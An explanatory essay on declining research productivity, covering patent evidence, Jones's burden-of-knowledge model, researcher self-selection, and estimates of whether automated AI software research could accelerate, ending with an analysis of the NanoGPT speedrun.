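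The way the two groups adjust spending for inflation doesn't explain why Fort and colleagues' results differ from those of Bloom and colleagues. Fort and colleagues used consumer prices. Skilled wages have risen faster, so dividing by them instead would have shown slower growth in research effort and a larger rise in patents per unit of effort.

The choice of which firms to include matters more. Publicly traded firms, where patents per dollar fell, held 63% of the patents at the start of the period and 55% at the end. Manufacturing firms' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%, while the share from information, management and professional services grew to about two thirds. So breakthroughs per dollar may have held up because new directions such as software opened as older ones were depleted. Patents can rise across the whole economy even while each direction is being depleted,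 and the chip and crop studies were designed to detect that depletion.

In the second step, the link between patents and growth was strongest in the later years, but the growth that patents don't account for was especially low after 2002. Fort and colleagues conclude that growth has become harder to find but ideas have not.

### Whether a patent is an idea of constant size

That conclusion depends on what one patent is worth. Suppose each patent raises productivity by the same percentage on average, as in Kortum's model. The number of patents then measures ideas in the sense Bloom and colleagues use, and more patents per dollar means that ideas have become easier to find. But the extra patents should also have made the economy grow faster. They haven't, so the problem must arise after invention. Asterisk's case for blaming markets rests partly on Decker and colleagues' finding that the average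 firm's productivity was growing as fast as before while less productive firms gained market share.

Suppose instead that each patent adds one item to a growing stock of ideas, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model. Percentage growth then depends on the number of new patents relative to the number that already exist. If the stock had quadrupled, patents per dollar would also have to quadruple for a dollar to buy the same percentage growth. If patents per dollar rose by only 50%, percentage growth per dollar would fall to 1.5/4, or 38%, of its old level. Patents would be easier to get than before, but Bloom and colleagues would still be right that exponential growth was harder to achieve.

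The steady relationship between patents and growth doesn't settle which of these is true, because Fort and colleagues compare the percentage growth of a firm's sales per worker with the percentage growth of its patent stock. A firm with 100 patents needs ten new ones to increase its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs a hundred. If sales per worker then grow by the same percentage at both firms, each new patent has added a smaller percentage at the firm with 1,000.

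According to Asterisk, the 2025 version of the study found that the average patent's stock-market value had fallen. Asterisk interprets this as markets rewarding good inventions less than they used to, but the value could also have fallen because inventions became smaller. The rise in breakthroughs counts against the second explanation, though the breakthrough measure is based on how much later patents resemble an invention, not on how much the invention raised productivity.

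### Why payoffs fell

The case studies are good evidence that a unit of research effort now produces less percentage growth than it used to, though the size of the fall is uncertain. They are much weaker evidence about the cause. Bloom and colleagues favour the view that each advance makes the next one harder, but they also mention that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that a declining share of public money for basic research may have left everyone with less to build on. For crops, Guzey and colleagues suggest that some research only keeps yields from falling, because weeds and pests develop resistance. Researchers could then be having as many good ideas as ever while yields stay the same.

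Research productivity can fall because fewer experiments succeed or because each one costs more. Suppose 36% of a chip laboratory's experiments succeeded in its early years, and successes are as valuable now as they were then. If only 2% succeed now and experiments cost the same, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18. It has fallen by the same factor if 36% still succeed but each experiment costs 18 times as much. Bloom and colleagues' data contain total spending and total progress, so they don't show which of these happened. A value model trained on the early years would greatly overestimate the chance of success in the first case. In the second, its estimates could still be accurate, and the laboratory would only need to update the cost per experiment.

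## Careers, teams and the growing amount there is to learn

Experiments can become more expensive without becoming less likely to succeed, possibly because researchers have more to learn before they can run a useful one. Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008) models this idea and compares the model with American patent records. It starts from the premise that a laboratory can hand its equipment to newcomers, but each of them has to learn from scratch what earlier generations found out.

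### How the model works

In the model, people decide at the start of life whether to become ordinary workers or innovators. Innovators also choose a field, such as aircraft or drugs, and how much of the knowledge underneath it to learn. Aircraft design, for example, rests on fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. Let D be the depth of a field, meaning the total amount of knowledge underneath it, and let b be an innovator's breadth, meaning the share of that total the innovator learns. The amount learned is then b times D, and

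cost of study = (b · D)^c

Broader knowledge gives people more to combine, so Jones makes the number of ideas an innovator has each year proportional to b^k. He assumes that k is smaller than c, since otherwise it would always be worth learning more.

Innovators choose the breadth that leaves them the most income after paying for their studies. With these formulas, they always spend the fraction k/c of their lifetime earnings from ideas on study. If k = 1 and c = 2, that is half. Breadth costs more in a deeper field, so people choose less of it, and the fraction they spend stays the same.

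People also choose between fields. If drug researchers earned more than aircraft designers, newcomers would go into drug research and increasingly duplicate each other's work until the advantage disappeared. Earnings therefore even out across fields, so researchers in deep and shallow fields should get the same amount of education, a prediction Jones calls surprising.

Researchers in deeper fields have narrower expertise. If a given amount of study covers half of a shallow field, it covers only a quarter of a field twice as deep. In the model, putting an idea into practice takes all the knowledge underneath the field, so the shallow field has teams of two and the deep field has teams of four. Jones's real-life example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but needed Federico Faggin, who knew how to turn it into a working chip.

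As the economy grows, ideas earn more and people are willing to study more. Their expertise still narrows if depth grows faster than the amount they learn. If productivity, depth and spending on study all grow by 2% a year and c = 2, each person's knowledge grows by only 1% a year, so breadth shrinks by about 1% a year and halves in roughly 70 years.

Narrower researchers have fewer ideas each, which makes progress harder in the same way as depletion does. The exponent β in the idea production function becomes

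β = β₀ + k(d − 1/c)

where β₀ is what β would be if breadth never changed, including any depletion, and d is the percentage by which depth grows for each 1% rise in productivity. In the example above, d = 1 and the burden of knowledge adds 0.5 to β. Growth figures reveal only the total. Jones accepts that his mechanism could be the real explanation for what looks like depletion, or an extra obstacle on top of it. To find out whether it exists at all, he had to look at people's careers.

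### The evidence from inventors

Jones used 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 that list their inventors. He measured team size by the number of inventors on each patent. For specialisation, he checked whether the next patent of an inventor working alone fell into a different one of 414 technological classes. He measured depth by the size of each patent's citation tree (the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on) compared with others from the same year.

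Patents don't give inventors' ages, so Jones wrote a program that looked up names and postcodes on a public website of birth dates. It found a unique match for about 56,000 of 224,000 inventors. He used age at first patent as a stand-in for the length of education.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Education lengthens over time | Age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade |
| Researchers specialise more over time | The chance that a lone inventor switches class, 54% on average, fell by about 6% of its value per decade |
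| Teams grow over time | Inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33 |
| Researchers in deeper areas are more specialised | The chance of switching class was 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of tree size |
| Teams are larger in deeper areas | Among the largest trees, one standard deviation went with about one more inventor |
| Education is the same in deep and shallow areas | Age at first patent differed by at most about 0.1 years per standard deviation |

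The growth in teams is the most solid of these results, since Jones found it in all 36 of the broader categories he checked. Lone inventors became less likely to switch class in 34 of the 36. Age at first patent rose in 29, but significantly in only 12. The age sample also leans towards people who had once worked independently, because it relied on postcodes, which patents gave only when the inventor had not yet signed over the rights. Jones defends the sample by noting that these inventors' other patents belonged to companies about as often as other people's did.

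The evidence that inventors in different fields get equal amounts of education is weaker than it looks. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and amusement-device patents 1.41, yet the average ages of first-time inventors in the two categories were 29.9 and 29.5. But Jones calculated these ages only for people whose first patent came between 23 and 33, because he couldn't be sure that an older person was new to patenting. A field in which many people start at 40 would therefore have much the same average age as one where hardly anyone does.

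In the working paper, Jones (2005) derived the six patterns from the model and then tested them, while the final article presents them as facts for the model to explain. One simple model fits all six, which is impressive, but a model can fit the direction of a trend without explaining much of the fall in research productivity.

As a rough calculation, if each inventor were still named on as many patents as in 1975, larger teams would have cut the ratio of patents to inventors by about a quarter by 1999. Starting 1.6 years later takes about another 5% off a 35-year career. If research productivity fell by 5% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy, it would have fallen by about 70% over the same 24 years. Longer training and larger teams could explain part of that fall, but probably not most of it, unless more specialized researchers also have less valuable ideas.

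### Scientists and mathematicians

The trends in training and teamwork extend beyond patents. Jones (2005), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that the age at which Nobel Prize winners did their prize-winning work rose by about 5.8 years per century. Their age at their highest degree rose by about 4.1 years, so longer education could account for most of the delay. American doctorates also lengthened in all major fields between 1967 and 1986, and co-authorship has increased in almost every field of science since the 1950s.

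Risha, Lin and colleagues, in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, measured specialisation in the publications of 2.8 million scientists. They called someone a specialist if at least half of their papers were in a single field, out of 292, and a generalist otherwise. The share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s.

Most scientists keep the style they start with. Among about 455,000 scientists with longer records, 77% stayed on the same side of the 50% line throughout their careers. This fits Jones's assumption that people choose their breadth once, at the beginning. It also suggests that generalists have become rarer mainly because newcomers start out narrower.

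According to Risha and colleagues, the researchers behind two 2019 studies assumed that people change style over their careers but did not test this thoroughly. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili used the subject classification of mathematics, while Zeng and colleagues reported that scientists increasingly switch between topics. Steimer also finds that scientists become better at linking distant work as they age. These findings can be reconciled, because people can move to a new topic or make a different kind of contribution while their papers stay as concentrated as before. Jones also points out that someone in a team may move between fields as often as ever while knowing less about each, so he tracked only inventors who worked alone.

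Risha and colleagues also found that interdisciplinary teams of only generalists were 31% more likely than teams of only specialists to write one of the 5% most disruptive papers, after allowing for team size, year and career age. This fits Jones's model, in which individuals have the ideas and the team only helps to carry them out, so a group of specialists doesn't fully replace one person who knows several subjects. But people who become generalists may have been more inventive to begin with.

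### Other reasons for long training

The strongest objection to Jones's thesis is that training could get longer even if there were no more to learn. *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (Westover, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, draws on the sociologist Randall Collins, who argued in 1979 that rising educational requirements often reflect competition for status. As more people earn doctorates, a doctorate distinguishes them less, and employers also start to ask for postdoctoral work and publications. Westover points out that American doctorates take longer than European ones in many fields, although the frontier of knowledge is the same in both places.

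Age at first patent avoids part of this problem, since nobody needs a degree to file one. Jones's main reply is that education lengthened while expertise narrowed. If there were no more to learn than before, people who studied longer should have ended up knowing about more things. This counts against the idea that people simply study more. It is less convincing against the explanation that people compete for jobs, because a postdoctoral researcher who spends four extra years publishing on a supervisor's problem may finish both older and more specialized.

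Knowledge can also become easier to absorb. The periodic table let chemists learn one pattern instead of the separate properties of dozens of elements. Researchers also don't have to learn everything their work depends on, since a biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. Jones accepts that a scientific revolution could simplify what people need to know, and that better teaching could offset the growth of knowledge. But he points out that lone inventors have become less likely to change fields, which should not have happened if simpler theories, better teaching and better tools had kept up with that growth.

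### Less able researchers on average

Output per researcher can also fall because of who becomes a researcher. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the people with the most talent for research would mostly have gone into it anyway, so the expansion brought in less talented researchers.

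Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from pay because they can't observe it directly. In a national survey that followed college graduates, people who left research had earned less than the researchers who stayed, and people who moved into research had earned more than other non-researchers. So the researchers closest to leaving were weaker than average. Combining this with census data, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Most of the fall came from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who became researchers declined, which offset the fall slightly.

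The 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, so effective research effort grew about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the number of researchers. The same productivity growth from less added effort implies a smaller β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu find that correcting for this raises the long-run growth rate that standard models predict by a factor of 1.85, or by half a percentage point in Charles Jones's 1995 model. Predicted growth is inversely proportional to β, so the correction lowers their estimate of β by about 46%. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 5% a year, and the 1.2 points are a smaller share of that, about a quarter.

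Ekerdt and Wu call the effect transitional because average ability stops falling once the share of workers in research stops rising. But average ability recovers only if research becomes more selective again.

In a July 2026 appendix to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) report that inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. They acknowledge that a growing burden of knowledge could produce the same pattern if inventors now gain less from their early years of experience.

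Their evidence from test scores is harder to explain that way. They compared two groups of young Americans, surveyed from 1979 and from 1997, who took the same armed forces aptitude test. Among those who became scientists or engineers, the later group had lower and more varied scores, but everyone else's scores did not change this way. The participants took the test in their teens or early twenties, mostly before any research training, so the amount a researcher has to learn can't have caused the difference. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found something similar in Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially when universities admitted more of them after 2002.

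### Telling a heavier burden from fewer ideas

How narrowly researchers specialize is the clearest evidence for telling the burden of knowledge apart from depletion. In Jones's model, researchers specialize more narrowly only when their field has more knowledge to master. A shortage of good ideas attracts fewer people to a field but doesn't narrow each person's expertise. Depletion alone should, if anything, encourage inventors to leave an exhausted field, yet they switched fields less often. Team size is weaker evidence, because the remaining problems in a depleted field may simply need more people or equipment.

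If the obstacle is the amount there is to learn, better textbooks or a simpler theory should raise output, but better teaching would help much less if the easy ideas are gone. Experiments run by fully trained researchers should succeed as often as they used to in the first case, while even the best-trained researchers would fail more often in the second. Jones's data can't settle this because patent records don't include failed experiments.

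The burden of knowledge can also lower the hit rate without any change in the base rate. Jones notes that people with broad expertise may be better at judging which of their ideas are feasible and important. If so, researchers with narrower expertise will pick more bad ideas from the same pool.

An AI system that can absorb a whole literature might therefore be especially useful. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that combining knowledge from many areas may be an essential advantage of AI, because each person can know only a shrinking share of the total. He cites GNoME, a system for discovering materials, as an early example. In his older model, such a system could remove the part of β that comes from narrowing expertise, but β₀ would remain, along with any depletion.

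Jones also warns about bottlenecks, since research consists of many tasks and a slow one holds up the rest. In his formula for the rate of progress, if AI starts out no cheaper than people for a given amount of work and then becomes infinitely good at half of all research tasks, with the budget unchanged, progress becomes four times as fast. This assumes a moderate setting for the bottlenecks (θ = −1 in his notation). If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, progress only doubles. AI may far outperform any person at reading the literature, but someone still has to grow the cells and wait for the results.

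## Estimates of whether AI research is getting harder

AI research does not have to wait for cells to grow, and AI systems already do part of the work. Better systems could therefore speed up the research that produces the next ones, even without more researchers or computers. Whether progress would keep speeding up depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. To estimate this, several groups have fitted the idea production function to AI software.

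### Output, effort and their ratio

These groups usually measure the quality of AI software by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. If developers needed 300 units of compute to reach a given level of performance last year and need 100 this year, software quality has tripled. Better algorithms or better data can produce such savings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019.

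Effort is harder to count. Some groups count the authors or papers in a field, and others combine a laboratory's staff with the compute it uses for experiments. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field, a narrow count, such as the people working on the best chess programs, can grow much faster than a broad one, such as everyone working on game-playing programs, because it starts from a lower base.

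Researchers estimate r = λ/β, the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort when both rates are steady. If both quality and effort triple every year, r is 1. The value of r is also the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

If AI systems did all the research, progress would speed up on its own gains only if r were above 1. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so effort E rises in proportion to software quality A. Putting A in place of E in the growth equation gives, apart from a constant,

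growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

which rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

### What happens after software quality doubles

Suppose AI systems take over all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, and the first doubling of software quality takes 30 days. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) shows how to calculate how long the next doubling would take.

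If r is 0.7, one doubling of software quality takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 doublings of total research, so each doubling needs 2^1.43 = 2.69 times as much research as the last. The AI workforce has only doubled, so the next doubling takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long. If r is 1.4, each doubling needs 2^0.71 = 1.64 times as much research as the last, so with twice the workforce the next doubling takes 1.64/2 = 0.82 times as long.

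| Doubling of software quality | Days if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 54 | 20 |
| Fourth | 73 | 17 |
| Fifth | 98 | 14 |

Even with r at 0.7, software quality rises 32-fold in about ten months before progress becomes slow. With r at 1.4, the same rise takes about three and a half months, and the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 167 days of the start. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as software approached the limits of the hardware.

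AI research gets harder in both columns. Even when r is 1.4, each doubling takes 64% more research than the last, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. An r above 1 is therefore not evidence against depletion. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a β of about 0.2 for chips, which gives an r of about 5, yet chips are still one of the standard examples of falling research productivity.

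### Estimates from past progress

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Software | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, the chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming, used to allocate resources | Publishing authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Publishing authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | Publishing authors | 1.6 |
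| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | Publishing authors | 3.5 |

The Stockfish estimate has the best data. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change, so the measure of effort includes failed attempts. The standard error is 0.15, so r could still be above 1. Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of the other four estimates, which they used to update a broad initial guess. The likely range for computer vision was 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, puts more weight on Stockfish because its data are better. But Stockfish isn't much like a language model, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures savings in data instead of compute.

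In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) added language models to the fields studied. Counting papers as research effort, they got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

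Ho and Whitfill also tried using OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022 as the measure of effort. In natural logarithms, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and the software quality of language models by 1.1 (roughly a tripling). They guessed that compute makes up two thirds of research spending. Then

growth in effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

Both measures leave out ideas from elsewhere. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than the companies. If so, including it would raise r.

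Eth and Davidson's best guess is higher, between 1 and 4. They begin with estimates like the 1.4 for computer vision and argue that two other kinds of progress could each double it. One is improvement after the main training run, such as giving a system better tools, and the other is new abilities that compute savings don't capture. Each doubling is right only if the effort behind those gains grew no faster than the effort already counted, which nobody has measured. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 if computing hardware stops growing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial boost from automation.

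### Whether more researchers can make up for less compute

Past AI progress came from increases in both researchers and compute, but automation would multiply only the researchers. If compute has a weight of two thirds and researchers one third in the standard Cobb–Douglas formula for research effort, doubling the researchers while compute stays fixed multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Ho and Whitfill point out that this weighting divides all their estimates of r by three, which puts every one below 1.

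Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024 to study how four AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. In their simpler model, each 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. That suggests researchers and compute can replace each other fairly easily, so extra AI researchers could make up for a lack of compute.

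But larger AI systems may also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its latest systems, the estimate fell to about zero. If that estimate is right, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve almost nothing.

We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

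### Feedback from current AI systems

AI systems still do only part of AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether each improvement already speeds up research enough to produce the next one sooner. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The numbers are the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of AI capability, the number of points gained when software quality rises by a factor of 2.7 (one unit of natural logarithm), and r.

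They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Past systems trained with 2.7 times as much compute scored about 6.5 points higher, and they assume that better software has the same effect. They set r to 1 because software quality and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. One more point then has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

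Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was little clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported getting about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point, whereas meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in people's work raises total research effort by less, because research also needs compute. But they think the benefit per point has been rising.

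Their conclusion that the feedback is too weak depends heavily on r. The tripling of software quality comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first phase of training. They also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year for AI software as a whole. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9%. But effort may also have grown faster, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

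In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who cite the same work, accept that AI hasn't reached the threshold but think it is probably getting close.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Estimates of r assume that growth in software quality comes from research, but some of it may come from bigger computers. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They trained small networks with one improvement removed or replaced at a time, and measured how much more compute the networks needed to perform as well.

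Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the improvements made it 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate effects. Even after adding gains from other studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement at small scale.

The missing gains appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared networks of different sizes. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach an easy performance target, 29 times less to reach a harder one, and about 77 times less at 2017 compute levels. They estimate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 scale, measured in logarithms. The evidence for this estimate is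 limited, because they could reconstruct only a 3,360-fold gain out of the 22,000-fold total, and they extrapolated from networks with no more than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

Gains that grow with scale can hide the fact that a field is running out of ideas. Suppose researchers had invented the transformer and then found nothing else. As companies bought more compute, its measured advantage would still have grown from 8-fold to 29-fold to 77-fold. Anyone who compared that growth with research effort would wrongly conclude that researchers were still finding good ideas.

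The effect on r could be large. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale. If effort tripled every year, r would be ln 1.5/ln 3 = 0.37 at small scale and ln 2.5/ln 3 = 0.83 at the largest. A value model trained on a company's experiments run while compute was growing quickly could similarly attribute gains from larger computers to the research direction.

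Growing compute may also produce new ideas. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have picked the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, in which case growth in compute would replenish the supply of easy ideas only while it continued. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found ideas suited to large scale because they were looking for ideas of that kind. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look instead for ideas that make better use of small training runs, and the past would then be a poor guide to how many they would find.

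### Ordinary depletion or depletion outrun

By the measure economists use for chips, AI research is getting harder very quickly. If software quality and research effort both triple every year, research productivity falls by two thirds a year, compared with 6.8% for chips. Each doubling of software quality then takes twice as much research as the last.

On one reading, AI is a normal field that has received an extraordinary amount of money. Its easy ideas run out as they do elsewhere, and progress will slow when companies can no longer keep multiplying staff and compute. Some parts of AI software also have little room to improve. For example, if a program already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast. When researchers at METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, the gains nearly stopped after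 a few thousand dollars per run.

On the other reading, ideas are getting harder to find, but research effort can grow faster than the difficulty. AI systems add to the research workforce as they improve, unlike better seeds or cancer drugs. Estimates of r on both sides of 1 are consistent with this, and the 9% figure is an average over a period in which AI's contribution grew. The weakness of this reading is that the higher estimates of r come from years when compute was growing quickly, while the argument for a software-only acceleration depends on r staying high after compute stops growing.

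Ho and Whitfill propose randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. If the groups with little compute find nearly as many improvements, compute has mattered less than the historical figures suggest, and a larger AI workforce could sustain progress. If they find very few, past estimates of r are of little use for predicting what more researchers could do with a fixed stock of computers.

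## Progress curves within a single direction or benchmark

Figures such as r average over a whole field, which contains many directions at different stages. The usual picture of progress within one direction is an S-curve, in which performance rises slowly at first, then quickly, then flattens towards a ceiling. If a laboratory could tell where a direction stood on its curve, it would know roughly how much more progress to expect.

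### The S-curve in technology studies

S-curves are the most widely used growth curves in technology forecasting, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). The standard version is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + a·e^(−gt))

Here y is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, g is the early growth rate, and a sets when the rise happens. The same curve follows from a simple rule about growth:

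growth rate of y = g · (1 − y/L)

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is still 90% of its early value when performance reaches 10% of the ceiling, and half its early value when performance reaches 50%. That halfway point is the inflection point, where the absolute gain per year peaks.

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised S-curves among managers in the 1980s, urging companies to move to a new technology before the old one flattened. He plotted performance against research effort instead of time, which matters because a curve drawn against time also flattens when people leave the field. Forecasters also fit S-curves to counts of patents or active ideas, but these measure activity, not performance.

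In 1992 Clayton Christensen tested the idea on the disk-drive industry. Individual components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at much higher levels in some firms than in others. Firms that switched early to a new component gained no strategic advantage. Christensen suggested that a forecast that a technology was maturing could itself cause a slowdown. A firm that expects a plateau moves its engineers elsewhere, and progress then stops. A value model that rates a direction as exhausted could have the same effect.

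*Beyond S-curves* (2022) cites work by Andersen that found S-curves in 56 groups of technologies, from chemicals to non-industrial fields. But it notes that the fit is certain only once the curve is well advanced, while forecasts are most useful early on.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Suppose performance in a direction starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The table gives the logistic curve for three different ceilings.

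| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 929 |

If measurements are off by about 10%, nobody could reliably tell the three curves apart after three years, even though one ceiling is a hundred times another. The inflection points come after about 7, 10 and 13 years.

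The ceiling of a real research direction can be harder to estimate, because progress need not slow as gradually as the logistic formula assumes. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes curves that grow at a constant rate until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Even perfect and unlimited data from below that point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

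Fitted curves also consistently underestimate future growth. *Forecasting* (2020) warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as they can. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, with the inflection point close to the present. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters have kept announcing an imminent peak while production has kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

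Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will stop abruptly. They also recommend using outside knowledge, such as a physical limit. A fitted S-curve tends to underestimate how much progress a direction has left, whereas a value model trained on the direction's early successes is more likely to overestimate it.

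### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, provides an unusually complete public record of one research direction. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, starting from a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a fixed level of accuracy at predicting web text, but they can change nearly everything else. Because the hardware is fixed, growth in computing power can't inflate the results the way it may have for AI software as a whole.

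METR counted 82 records up to April 2026, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. In an earlier analysis of the first 77 records, METR used an AI coding agent to help sort them by where each idea came from. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas adapted from existing work 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. The product of these three factors is roughly the 31-fold total speed-up from the 77 records.

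Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That one was Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training that developers of much larger models have since adopted. METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Ideas rated shallow or moderate together account for about 21 of the 31-fold speed-up, but deep ideas appeared throughout. Record 58, for example, introduced an attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that relates words to each other) with no clear precedent.

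Progress changed abruptly around record 19, in January 2025. The speed-ups in the table follow from METR's totals.

| | Up to record 19 | Records 19 to 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Total speed-up | About 14 times | About 2.3 times |
| Average cut in training time per record | About 14% | About 1.3% |
| Labour cost of each further 1% | About $200 | About $2,500 |

To estimate labour costs, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 records between them. They estimated that six of those records, with a combined improvement of 9.8%, took about 140 hours in total. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six records that METR could check, so METR multiplied all of them by 1.58. At $150 an hour, the labour for the whole contest came to roughly $250,000, about $200,000 of it after record 19. The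 later records cut training time by 57%, which is about 84 successive cuts of 1%, so each 1% cut cost a little under $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

### Depletion or steady returns

The jump at record 19 seems to reflect contestants running short of known techniques to copy. METR estimates that copying a technique took about two hours of work per 1% of speed-up, and that inventing one took about eight times as long. The move from copying to inventing could therefore explain most of the rise in hours. The early records took little work partly because other people had already done the research. A value model trained on those records would learn that small changes bring large speed-ups, but not that the supply of known techniques was limited.

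METR finds that after record 19, the effort needed for each further 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Speed doubled, so 2^β is about 1 and β, the rate at which progress gets harder, is about 0. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range and calls the conclusion very weak.

The estimates are also too rough to rule out slow depletion. If the speedrun were getting harder at the same rate as chips, with a β of about 0.2, doubling the speed would raise the effort needed for a further 1% gain by only about 15%. METR's scaling factor alone has a 95% range from 1.07 to 2.62. The AI model's guesses of hours worked were only weakly related to what contributors remembered. For one record, it guessed seven hours, while the person who set it reported 40.

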